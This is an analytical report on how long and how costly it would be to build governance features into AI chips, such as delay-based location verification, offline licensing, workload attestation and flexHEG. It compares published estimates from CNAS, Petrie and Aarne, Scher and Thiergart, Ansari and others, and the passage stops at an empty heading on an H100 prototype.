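# Lead-time and cost estimates for governance features in AI chips

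## Governance features in AI chips and why their lead time matters

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in an AI chip, or in the equipment around it, that verify or enforce a rule about the chip's use. Such a feature might confirm that a chip is still in the country to which the seller shipped it, stop the chip when a licence expires, or produce signed evidence of how much computation went into training an AI model. Most of the detailed designs date from 2024 or later, and they are mainly intended for enforcing US export controls on chips and checking compliance with possible international agreements on AI. Many of the features do not yet exist in the form their proponents describe, so a policy that depends on one also depends on an estimate of its cost and lead time. Lead time is the time from a stated starting decision to a stated result, such as first shipment or wide coverage.

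### The chips and the companies behind them

The AI chips discussed here are accelerators, which are data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the calculations for training and running AI models. Developers of the most advanced models typically connect more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). As of 2023, high-end data-centre accelerators made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so a rule about them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

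Several companies handle an AI chip before it is used. A designer, such as Nvidia or AMD, draws up the circuits and writes the low-level code. A foundry then manufactures the chip. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. A server builder mounts the chips alongside ordinary processors, network cards and cooling, and a cloud operator or AI developer runs the finished machines. This division of labour determines which governance features each company can add. Changing the chip itself requires the designer, while a server builder or an outside firm could put a protective box around it. The operator keeps the chip for years and has the time and tools to tamper with it.

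### Signed code and signed evidence

Firmware is low-level software stored on the chip's board. A modern accelerator normally accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key in protected memory. At start-up, a feature called Secure Boot checks the signature and blocks any firmware that fails. Rollback protection compares the release's version number with a stored value so that an owner cannot return to an older version with known security flaws. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that outsiders who want a new firmware feature therefore need substantial help from the chip's designer, or at least from the maker of some other component on the board. They also describe the most common physical attack, in which the attacker swaps the firmware and then disturbs the chip's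 supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. A chip without protection against this may accept the false firmware.

In remote attestation, the chip does the signing. It measures the firmware it has loaded, signs the result with its own private key and sends it to a distant party, who checks the signature against the chip's public key. If the owner can read out the private key, the scheme fails, because another device could then sign in the chip's name. Confidential computing, which Nvidia's H100 supports, combines attestation with features that hide data and code from the machine's operator. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025), however, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues noted that GPU versions of confidential computing did not yet cover work spread over several GPUs, which every large training run involves, and that Nvidia had suggested its next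 generation would.

Commercial chip security mostly protects an owner or customer against somebody else, but governance features have to work even if the owner is the attacker. Much of the later literature starts from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report found that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the necessary features, but that companies do not typically design those features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. A large part of the disagreement about lead times is over how much protection against such attackers a given policy requires.

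### The main proposals

Location verification is a response to chip smuggling. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. In the leading version of location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. The delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

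With offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a valid licence key, which must be renewed periodically. O'Gara and colleagues divide the scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a short message, signed by a regulator or the manufacturer, that permits a stated amount of computation. The meter counts use, for example in clock cycles, and the throttle slows the chip or shuts it down once the allowance runs out. Each licence names one chip and carries a number that must rise with every renewal, so an owner cannot share a licence between chips or use it twice. Intel already sells a related product, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions.

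Workload attestation would provide signed evidence about the job a chip has run. The simplest kind would report how much computation the chip did. A more demanding kind would distinguish AI training from other work, and the most demanding would show that a developer left out a forbidden dataset or ran a required safety test, without exposing the model or the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 mechanisms by technical readiness, lists governance-grade attestation of this last kind among those that still need research and development. The H100 has operation counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they can be tampered with through firmware.

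FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is the most ambitious of the four. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the main reports on it. A second processor, the guarantee processor, would share a protected enclosure with the accelerator and could inspect, encrypt and sign all data passing between the accelerator and the outside world. Its rules could be changed after sale, and the power to change them could be given to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Petrie and Aarne's group suggests that the guarantee processor might block the accelerator unless it receives a firmware update about every three months. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the secret keys and could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses.

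### Software, added hardware or new silicon

These proposals require changes at different levels of the system, and most have a light and a heavy version. Petrie and Aarne sort the possible changes into software, firmware, retrofitted hardware, and hardware that the designer builds into the chip or its board.

| Proposal | Least change for a basic version | What a stronger version adds |
|---|---|---|
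| Location verification | Software or firmware on chips that already support attestation | Hardware with strong tamper resistance |
| Offline licensing | A firmware update on chips with suitable security features | A dedicated security module in new chips |
| Workload attestation | Software that uses confidential computing | Tamper-detecting meters on servers, or new circuits in the chip |
| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor and enclosure fitted to existing machines | Both parts designed into the board or chip |
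| Embedded off-switches (many small licence checks across the chip) | A new chip | Nothing further |

Software is the quickest to deploy and the easiest for an owner to alter. Firmware is harder to replace, but it is only as secure as the device's existing protections. Retrofitted hardware reduces dependence on the chip designer and may be the only option for countries that cannot buy the newest chips, but an attacker can more easily detach it. The UN board notes that add-on power meters and network monitors can attest to energy use and communication patterns but cannot observe the computation inside the chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts these limits to allow faster deployment. Its design could in principle use off-the-shelf parts and would rely on guards and access controls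 at the site for much of its security.

Building a governance feature into the chip gives the best security and the fullest access to data, since signals that never leave the chip are hard to intercept. But it needs the manufacturer's help and cannot be added to chips already sold. The policy paper *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* therefore recommends staged deadlines from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls: delay-based location verification could come quickly, while other mechanisms may need years of research.

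### How hard the owner will try to defeat it

Physical interference with a tamper-evident device leaves marks that an inspector can find. A tamper-proof device would resist interference even without inspections, but engineers treat that as an ideal. Tamper evidence is cheaper to build but requires inspections, which shifts part of the burden from the chip company to a public agency.

Which of the two a policy needs depends on the opponent. CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

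A numerical example shows the difference between the last two. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, uses the standard result that a covert adversary has no incentive to cheat when the probability of detection times the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain. If cheating would bring an owner $100 million and discovery would cost it $1 billion in lost chip supplies, any chance of discovery above 10% deters it. Seals with occasional inspections might well provide that. If discovery costs the owner nothing, no rate of detection is high enough, and the hardware alone has to prevent cheating.

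Petrie and Aarne draw a similar distinction based on what is being guaranteed. Tamper evidence is enough to check claims about what a chip has already done. A commitment about future use also needs a mechanism to disable the chip when tampered with, because an owner willing to break the agreement openly would otherwise just remove the device. Ansari argues for tamper evidence as the general standard, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear material, because a state laboratory can dissect and alter a single chip but doing so to thousands is economically implausible. This argument is persuasive where inspectors have access, but much weaker for smuggled chips, whose new owner will never admit an inspector. Ansari also regards a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would spread through a whole production run, as the graver threat from states.

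Estimates can depend more on who will try to break a feature than on which mechanism is chosen, so an estimate for offline licensing has to specify the adversary. For a minimally adversarial customer, it could be a firmware update, and CNAS suggested trying early versions on exports already planned for places with a high risk of diversion. Against a covert opponent, it needs tamper-evident casing and an inspection programme. Against an opponent who attacks openly, it needs defences against voltage attacks and key extraction. These may require a new chip design, and CNAS estimated that hardening chips would take 18 months to 4 years.

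### What a year of delay costs

Chip companies keep selling accelerators while engineers work on these features. O'Gara and colleagues note that the longer development takes, the larger the pool of chips without the mechanisms, and that those chips are harder to govern. In a made-up example, the industry ships 1 million accelerators in one year, then 2 million, 4 million and 8 million, so the installed base (all accelerators sold and in use) reaches 15 million after four years if none retire. A feature present from the start of the third year is on 80% of them. With one more year of delay it is on 53%, and the number of chips without it rises from 3 million to 7 million. Fast growth quickly reduces the share of older chips, but it also means that each year of delay adds more chips without the feature. Old accelerators eventually stop mattering for the largest training runs but remain useful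 for other work, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts a substantial transition during which a significant share of the world's computing capacity lies outside any hardware regime.

Delay could also weaken governments' leverage. CNAS observed that a small number of allied countries hold the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so only a few governments would have to agree for every cutting-edge chip to carry a feature. A requirement such as that in the Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, depends on the same concentration. Ansari argues that this leverage may not last. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and the strongest mechanisms may take about as long to develop as the concentration lasts. By the time the designs are ready, the countries that want to mandate them may no longer control enough of the supply.

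It is unclear how soon that could happen. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is "generations behind" in key segments, another that self-sufficiency is years or decades away, and a third that domestic chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. The argument therefore supports starting early but does not give a deadline. A mandate could also shorten the window. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own development, and a feature that buyers distrust might have the same effect. CNAS expects the reverse if the features are good, since they would allow narrower controls and give foreign firms less reason to drop American suppliers. Even if chip making stays concentrated, AI developers are learning to train models with less hardware spread over more sites, which makes control over chips less effective.

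O'Gara and colleagues conclude that, because lead times are long, research cannot wait until a government wants the feature. CNAS adds that governments need not use a feature once it is installed, so early work leaves them the option of deciding later. CNAS also warned in its December 2024 paper that rushing a feature without prior research and testing may force a bad compromise between security and usability. The schedule for flexHEG shows how little time there is. Petrie and Aarne aimed to have it ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030, yet in April 2026 Ansari still listed flexHEG among ideas without working prototypes.

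### The literature from 2024 to 2026

A small group of people wrote most of the work behind the estimates. Onni Aarne was lead author of the first CNAS report and co-wrote the flexHEG series. James Petrie co-wrote that series and the paper by O'Gara and colleagues, and designed a licensing scheme and an off-switch. When several of these documents give the same range of years, the range may come from a single judgement.

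- January 2024: CNAS publishes the report that introduces the three adversarial settings.
- April 2024: Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes offline licensing through a firmware update.
- July and August 2024: the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sketches the flexHEG idea, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, develop it in an interim report.
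- December 2024: CNAS condenses its earlier work into recommendations for US policymakers.
- April 2025: the full flexHEG series appears in three parts. In the third, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss uses between states.
- June 2025: the UN Scientific Advisory Board publishes its brief on verification.
- July 2025: Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) compares verification on the chip with verification outside it.
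- September 2025: Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes licence checks throughout a new chip.
- April 2026: Ansari publishes the readiness ratings, and Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, survey ways to check that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or fabrication.
- July 2026: *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes circuits that slow a chip by degrees, and describes existing enforcement ideas as largely policy proposals that engineers could not yet build.

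## What the published estimates of years measure

Published estimates of how long governance features would take range from three months to twelve years. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the authors were timing. The three-month estimate ends with a demonstration of new firmware, while the twelve-year estimate ends when operators have replaced the chips in major data centres with tamper-proof ones. To compare two estimates, a reader needs to know which feature each one covers, which adversary that feature must withstand, which events start and end the period, and whose effort the authors assumed.

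### Five questions to ask of an estimate

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, published by James Petrie in April 2024, gave a rough figure of 3 months for a firmware-only proof of concept of offline licensing and 6 months for a more robust version. A year later, Petrie and Aarne estimated that flexHEG could be deployed in 2–4 years, through either a firmware update or retrofitted parts. The later range is eight times as long at each end, but the two estimates cover different work. Licensing firmware only has to check a key, whereas flexHEG needs a way to record computation across many accelerators and software to evaluate the records. The first estimate also ends at working firmware, while the second runs until deployment alongside leading accelerators.

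Estimates often give a number of years without specifying the adversary. The 2–4 years for flexHEG are based on a development plan with an enclosure that is only tamper-evident. Petrie and Aarne suggest a separate project for an enclosure that could withstand an open attack by a state, but only if promising approaches emerge. Their 2–4 years therefore cover checking what a chip has done, but not most of the enforcement that flexHEG's supporters hope for.

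In January 2024, CNAS published an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for work by leading chip firms, so the period starts when those firms begin the work. If it started at publication, the work would finish between July 2025 and January 2028. In April 2026, 27 months after the estimate was published, Ansari repeated the same range as the time still to come. That is reasonable if no firm had begun the work, and too pessimistic if one had. Petrie and Aarne say more explicitly that their longest range begins when the accelerator manufacturer "begins actively working on it".

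An estimate can end at a proof of concept, a tested design, a first deployment or coverage of most chips in use. Definitions of coverage also differ. Petrie and Aarne's longest estimate ends when accelerators without flexHEG are no longer useful for developing the most advanced models, even if many are still used for other work. Ansari's ends at "sufficiently widespread deployment", without a percentage. Petrie and Aarne's definition may be enough for a policy about the largest training runs, but their estimate would be too short for export enforcement, which has to deal with smuggled chips of any age that are still worth using.

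The last question is about effort. CNAS assumed "involved technical effort" by the companies that design the chips. Petrie and Aarne assumed a large outside project and broke its work into tasks:

- 2–10 person-years to adapt existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators
- 12–44 person-years to study existing network controllers and design a trustworthy guarantee processor
- about 24 person-years to record what groups of accelerators compute
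- 14 person-years or more for software that checks those records against a rule

The total is at least 52 to 92 person-years, not counting the work of integrating the parts. Finishing in three years would take 17 to 31 specialists working throughout. Hiring more people would shorten the schedule only up to a point, because the tasks depend on one another. For example, the software that evaluates the records depends on those records being reliable.

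### The ranges side by side

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an agreement. They estimated 1–3 years for adding a security processor and enclosure to existing chips, and 2–5 years for features in new chips, including the time for those chips to make up nearly all the chips in use. The longest estimate comes from an individual forecaster, who in early 2026 put wide deployment of fully tamper-proof chips 6–12 years away, assuming substantial funding and the chip makers' cooperation.

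| Estimate | Feature | Adversary | Start | End | Whose effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*: 3 months, or 6 for a more robust version | Offline licensing in firmware | Smugglers and thieves, if the chip already has common security features | Not stated | Proof of concept, or robust firmware | Chip designer, by implication |
| CNAS: 18 months to 4 years | Tamper evidence and tamper-proofing for a chip's security functions | Three settings, one range | Leading firms begin work | Adequate hardware security | Leading chip firms |
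| Scher and Thiergart: 1–3 years | Added processor and enclosure | Well-resourced states | Governments already committed | Retrofit available | Governments with strong political will |
| Scher and Thiergart: 2–5 years | Features in new chips | Well-resourced states | Governments already committed | New chips saturate the stock | Governments with strong political will |
| Petrie and Aarne: 2–4 years | FlexHEG by firmware or retrofit | Owners who want to avoid detection | Launch of a large outside project | Deployment, if integration is straightforward | Outside developers, with some help from industry |
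| Petrie and Aarne: 3.7–7.9 years | FlexHEG built into all leading designs | Up to states attacking openly, depending on the enclosure | Manufacturer begins active work | Older chips drop out of frontier development | Accelerator manufacturers |
| Ansari: 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more | On-chip metering, proof of training and built-in enforcement | States that are parties to a treaty | Research begins | "Sufficiently widespread" deployment | Leading chip firms |
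| Individual forecaster: 6–12 years | Fully tamper-proof features | States | Early 2026 | Replacement of chips in major data centres | Chip makers, with ample funding |

Four of these ranges include the interval from two to three years: the CNAS range, both of Scher and Thiergart's, and Petrie and Aarne's shorter one. But the estimates differ considerably in how much could be done in that time. The result would be a hardened design in the CNAS estimate, a processor fitted beside existing chips in Scher and Thiergart's shorter range, a deployed retrofit in Petrie and Aarne's, and a nearly complete changeover of the world's accelerators in Scher and Thiergart's longer range.

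The estimates disagree most clearly about new chips. Ansari's two periods add up to 5.5–8 years, so the low end of that estimate is longer than the high end of Scher and Thiergart's. Petrie and Aarne's range overlaps both. Petrie and Aarne allow 2.7–3.9 years just for new chips to displace old ones after a launch, which casts doubt on the two-year low end of Scher and Thiergart's range. A two-year total would leave no time for design, unless governments retired older accelerators early or counted the stock as saturated while many older chips remained in use. Scher and Thiergart do assume substantial political will, which could make early retirement possible. Their lower figure therefore better describes what committed governments might achieve than what chip companies would do on their own.

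### What CNAS estimated

The CNAS report is the most widely reused source, and readers have taken three different figures from it. The most common is 18 months to 4 years. Ansari attributes to it a further 4 years for deployment, and the forecaster attributes to it 4–8 years for developing fully tamper-proof features.

The only numerical range in the report's summary is 18 months to 4 years. The summary says that firms could probably close the gaps in current chips' security features with moderate effort. The main difficulty is making the hardware secure enough, "particularly for tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing", and the range refers to that task. On this wording, the 4-year figure includes tamper-proofing, and neither figure includes the time needed to replace older chips. The summary adds that developing and deploying the mechanisms would take months in the most optimistic case and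 years in the most likely one. The estimate of months presumably refers to early licensing firmware, since hardening the hardware alone takes at least 18 months.

The 4–8 year estimate is harder to reconcile with the summary. The forecaster takes it from a breakdown in the full report that matches each threat model to the protection it needs and gives times for a minimal and an ideal solution. A longer time for the ideal solution would fit the summary's staged plan, which starts with firmware, then adds tamper evidence, and in later generations of chips works "toward full 'tamper-proofing'" so that inspections become less necessary. It would also mean that the tamper-proofing CNAS expects within 4 years falls short of the ideal. The sources would be consistent if "adequate" security still relies on some inspections and the ideal solution needs none.

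Another possibility is that the forecaster counted deployment twice. Ansari and the forecaster both give a maximum of 8 years, which is 4 years above the range in the summary, but Ansari describes the extra years as deployment and the forecaster describes them as development. If both drew on the same figure and Ansari's description is correct, the forecaster's 6–12 years include those deployment years as well as a separate 3–5 years for replacing chips. With the range in the summary, the forecaster's method would give about 3.5–8 years.

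In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could harden the security of AI chips in 18 months to 4 years of dedicated work. This narrow claim is the safest to cite. The 4–8 year figure should be cited only for the strictest standard, full tamper-proofing against an owner who attacks openly. A single CNAS range of "18 months to 8 years" would combine two tasks, and possibly deployment as well.

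### How the authors made their figures

Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules, as Petrie and Aarne point out, so outsiders cannot look up how long a comparable change took. They have relied on judgement, analogy and earlier estimates. The only measured data they use is how quickly new accelerators replace old ones.

The CNAS range appears to be its authors' judgement. The summary gives the two ends without a list of tasks or a probability that the true time lies between them. These omissions matter most for the lower end, because "as little as" 18 months describes a favourable case. A planner who used 18 months as the expected time would be relying on the least likely part of the range.

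Petrie based his estimates of 3 and 6 months on an analogy with Nvidia's 2021 restriction of cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. He thought a licence check would probably be simpler because it need not distinguish between kinds of work. The comparison supports ranking the two by difficulty, but it doesn't show how many months a licence check would take, because Petrie did not say how long the mining restriction had taken. He also warned that the time is hard to estimate without chip details that are not public. The estimates suggest that the change is small, but they are much less useful as a schedule for a company that must test the firmware on products worth billions of dollars.

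Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7–7.9 years adds two parts. The first is the time for new accelerators to displace old ones, 2.7 to 3.9 years, which comes from data on Nvidia chips that Epoch AI, a research institute, collected. This figure assumes that computing capacity keeps growing at its recent pace, and slower growth would keep old chips relevant for longer. The second is the time to change all leading designs, which they roughly estimate at 1–4 years. Their main support for this range is a report from unnamed sources that Nvidia takes 3 years to bring major architecture changes from design to rollout, so a change made in one year would have to be fairly small.

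Some of Petrie and Aarne's other numbers are targets, although they look like forecasts. They call for a tamper-evident enclosure that could be in use within 1–3 years, so they advise against relying on unproven technology. Large-scale readiness by 2027 is also a requirement they set for the design. If a project had begun when they published in April 2025, their own estimate of 2–4 years would have put completion between April 2027 and April 2029, so only the fastest outcomes would have met the target.

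Scher and Thiergart based their feasibility estimates on a literature review and discussions with experts, and described them as rough. They also made a narrower claim, that developers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. The two-year estimate covers design and testing but not the work of fitting it to machines in many data centres, which readers could easily miss if the figure were quoted beside the 1–3 years for an added processor.

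Ansari gives on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and built-in enforcement a range of 18 months to 4 years, taking the range from CNAS and making no new estimate. CNAS had applied it to hardening security functions, many of which chips already contained. The 18 months probably do not apply to a proof-of-training system, which nobody has yet built. Ansari also rates readiness on a scale of technical maturity, using the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. On-chip metering falls in the category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. For all three mechanisms, the readiness rating is probably the better guide, even though it gives no number of years.

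The forecaster started from the 4–8 years attributed to CNAS, subtracted about one year for progress since 2024, and added 3–5 years to replace the chips in major data centres. The forecaster acknowledged that the one-year reduction is uncertain. Petrie and Aarne mention a working flexHEG prototype, but it measures power use and is far from a hardened enclosure. The 3–5 years for replacement is also based more on judgement than on calculation. If computing capacity grew by a factor of 1.65 each year, as the forecaster assumed, new production would match the old stock in about 1.4 years. The forecaster then raised this figure to allow for slower production, delivery and installation.

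The same forecaster gave 3–8 years for retrofitted tamper-evident features backed by inspections, three or four years less than for a tamper-proof chip. Both estimates rise by about a year if companies wait for a government to draft the policy first. The totals therefore depend on the type of protection and the starting event, even when the forecaster's view of the engineering stays the same.

### How many of the estimates are independent

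Much of the later literature draws on the CNAS report, a collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, though not always in the same way.

Ansari reuses the CNAS report's numbers directly, and the forecaster adjusts them. Petrie and Aarne's report shares an author, Aarne, with the CNAS report. Their estimate of 1–4 years for changing chip designs has the same upper end as the CNAS range, and although they give a separate reason for it, Aarne's earlier judgement may well have influenced the figure. Scher and Thiergart are less closely connected to the CNAS report. They cite four works for the claim that on-chip location checks probably need stronger protection against tampering, and Aarne is an author of three of them, but their ranges could still reflect independent advice from the experts they consulted. Petrie's licensing estimate rests on its own analogy, but it concerns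 a much smaller change and so cannot confirm the CNAS range.

Shared origins reduce how much a reader learns from several estimates that agree. Suppose *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of the estimates is then only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

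*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.8, the figure falls to about 1.2, so the other four add little to the first. These correlations are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones. But where a later author copied a number, the correlation for that part of the estimate is close to 1, and the copy should not count as confirmation.

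The CNAS range may be right, and later writers may have reused it because they knew of no better one. But any error in it would reappear in every estimate built on it, and a wider range in a later paper might come from adding allowances to the same starting point. Epoch AI's displacement data is the clearest independent contribution, though it measures how fast companies replace chips, not how long a new security feature takes to develop.

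CNAS, the source of the most quoted range, is also a source for the view that tamper-proofing, the hardest part of the work, has little practical record. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the evidence for its practical success as limited, citing the CNAS report and a RAND study. It also cites CNAS when it lists making such protection affordable and scalable for advanced accelerators as an outstanding challenge. No completed project supports the upper limit of 4 years for tamper-proofing, and a planner who needs it should treat that figure as the one most likely to grow.

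## Estimating software and firmware changes to existing chips

Software and firmware changes take the least time because recent accelerators already have much of the security hardware these changes need. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) list delay-based location verification as a check that companies and regulators could introduce in about a year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a best-case estimate of six months from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie estimated that offline licensing could at best be deployed within 12 months, including on chips already sold. The reliability of these estimates depends on how much of each mechanism already exists and who has to write the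 rest.

### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described the basic scheme in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, and later proposals build on it. A check has five steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
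3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other landmarks repeat the check, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot record an old reply and play it back.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The message has to go out and back, so only half the round-trip time counts towards the distance:

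maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in ms ÷ 2)

A 10 ms round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark.

The true distance is usually much shorter than this limit, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. Brass and Aarne worked through an example with real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. Messages from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 ms one way, which gives a limit of 933 km, although the two cities are only about 400 km apart. Messages from Shanghai took 24.24 ms, which gives a limit of 4,848 km for a true distance of about 1,360 km. The Tokyo result rules out China. The Shanghai result leaves China possible, which would give officials a reason to investigate, but a chip in Japan with a poor connection could produce the same reading. Some readings give no information about location. The average round trip between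 Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 ms, which allows a distance of 35,600 km, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

### Why the landmarks go near the permitted chips

An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply or sending it by a long route, but making it look nearer would require the reply to arrive sooner than light allows. A smuggler in Shanghai could not match the 4.665 ms reply from Tokyo over any fibre cable, because light needs about 6.8 ms to cover 1,360 km of fibre. The check therefore has to require owners to prove that a chip is close to a permitted place. Brass and Aarne suggest setting a hard time limit and treating any slower reply as failing to rule out a restricted location.

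Landmarks should be in permitted countries, close to the data centres that bought the chips and far enough from restricted territory that a fast reply shows a chip is not there. If the nearest restricted territory is 1,000 km from a landmark, the limit is a 10 ms round trip. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so the limit for a landmark there would be 1 ms. A landmark inside China would help much less, because a smuggler could delay every reply to it and people acting for the Chinese government could tamper with it.

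The number of landmarks needed depends on the purpose. Brass and Aarne thought several dozen at most would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries, with a few on each distant continent and roughly one for each major city in East Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500. An unsigned implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites experiments that located machines to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

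That accuracy comes from statistics as well as physics. The plan uses the method from *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), in which landmarks first time messages to one another to learn how delay relates to distance in their region. They then draw a curve of distance against delay that about 95% of the measured distances fall below. This gives much smaller circles than a calculation based on the speed of light, but an owner with a private line faster than the ordinary internet could now make a chip look nearer than it is.

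Using the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, would stop even an owner with a radio or laser link from cheating. But it would raise the limit for the Tokyo chip to about 1,400 km, which reaches Shanghai, so an honest owner would fail the check. Based on trials with real network times, Brass and Aarne thought such failures might occur in more than half of cases. An estimate that promises both high accuracy and strong resistance to cheating should state which of these rules it uses.

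### What an estimator has to count

Most accelerators cannot run the network exchange, so a small program, the agent, has to run on the server's ordinary processor. Under the implementation plan, the agent only passes on messages that the accelerator has signed and never holds the private key. The timed reply also has to include the accelerator's signature, because otherwise a computer left behind in Malaysia could answer for chips that had gone to China. But this means the landmark also counts the time the accelerator takes to sign, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the limit. In the Gdansk example, the signature and the journey together would have to fit into 1 ms.

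| Task | What already exists | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Attestation tools for recent Nvidia chips | The timed exchange, and versions for different operating systems |
| Firmware | Signing with a key built into the chip | A quicker signed reply, if existing attestation is too slow |
| Attestation service | Services that check a chip's signature | Regular checks on millions of chips, and a record of the results |
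| Landmarks | Cloud servers for rent | Choice of sites, calibration, and protection against intrusion and overload |
| Key management | A unique key in each recent chip | Keys for the landmarks, and a way to cancel stolen ones |
| Testing | A prototype on H100 chips | Error rates by region and an outside security review |
| Older and disconnected chips | Inspections and export records | A separate check for each group |

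An automatic lock would add to this list. If a landmark does the timing and reports the result, the chip needs no clock of its own, but a chip that shuts itself down when it cannot confirm its location needs a reliable clock and a way to recognise genuine landmarks. Otherwise, a private data centre could impersonate the servers that the chip tries to reach, according to an engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The Chip Security Act avoids these tasks because nothing in it requires a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to the bill text quoted in *The Chip Security Act* by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill.

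Testing is the task most likely to run over schedule. If officials checked a million chips once a day and 1% of compliant chips failed by chance, they would get 10,000 false alarms daily. Under the implementation plan, each landmark sends about 20 messages and keeps the fastest time, and officials flag a chip only when suspicious results persist for hours or days. If the errors were unrelated, requiring failures on three days in a row would cut the false alarms to about one a day. But some errors recur because the network keeps sending traffic by the same detour. Brass and Aarne traced one message from Moscow to New York that covered about 11,050 km, against a direct distance of about 7,500 km. Repeating the check would not remove this kind of error, so engineers have to find such routes country by country. O'Gara and colleagues list accuracy in and around restricted countries, and operation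 across millions of chips, among the open research questions.

Trade associations have asked for validation at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund objects that the companies oppose the deployment that would produce this evidence. A trial period in which landmarks record results but no one is penalized would address both concerns, though it would delay when officials could rely on the results.

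Landmarks will be unable to reach some chips even after testing. Data-centre firewalls normally block messages from outside, so owners have to change their network settings. Sites that keep their machines off the internet cannot take part, and the Chip Security Act would let them use audits or certification instead. Avellar and Grunewald point out that landmarks cannot check a chip during shipping or storage, so a chip that disappears on the way never replies. Officials would notice only if they had a record of which chips should be online.

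The tasks overlap, so adding up their durations would overstate the total. Suppose that writing the code and setting up the landmarks take the same four months, testing takes three more, and owners then need six to install the update. The project would take 13 months. Doubling the number of programmers might halve the coding time, but it would not shorten the project, because testing would still have to wait for the landmarks. IAPS's six-month estimate could therefore be right for finishing the software even if most chips were still unchecked by then. The Chip Security Act would allow 180 days after enactment, about the same as IAPS's best case, which leaves no time for a failed test.

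### What the H100 prototype showed

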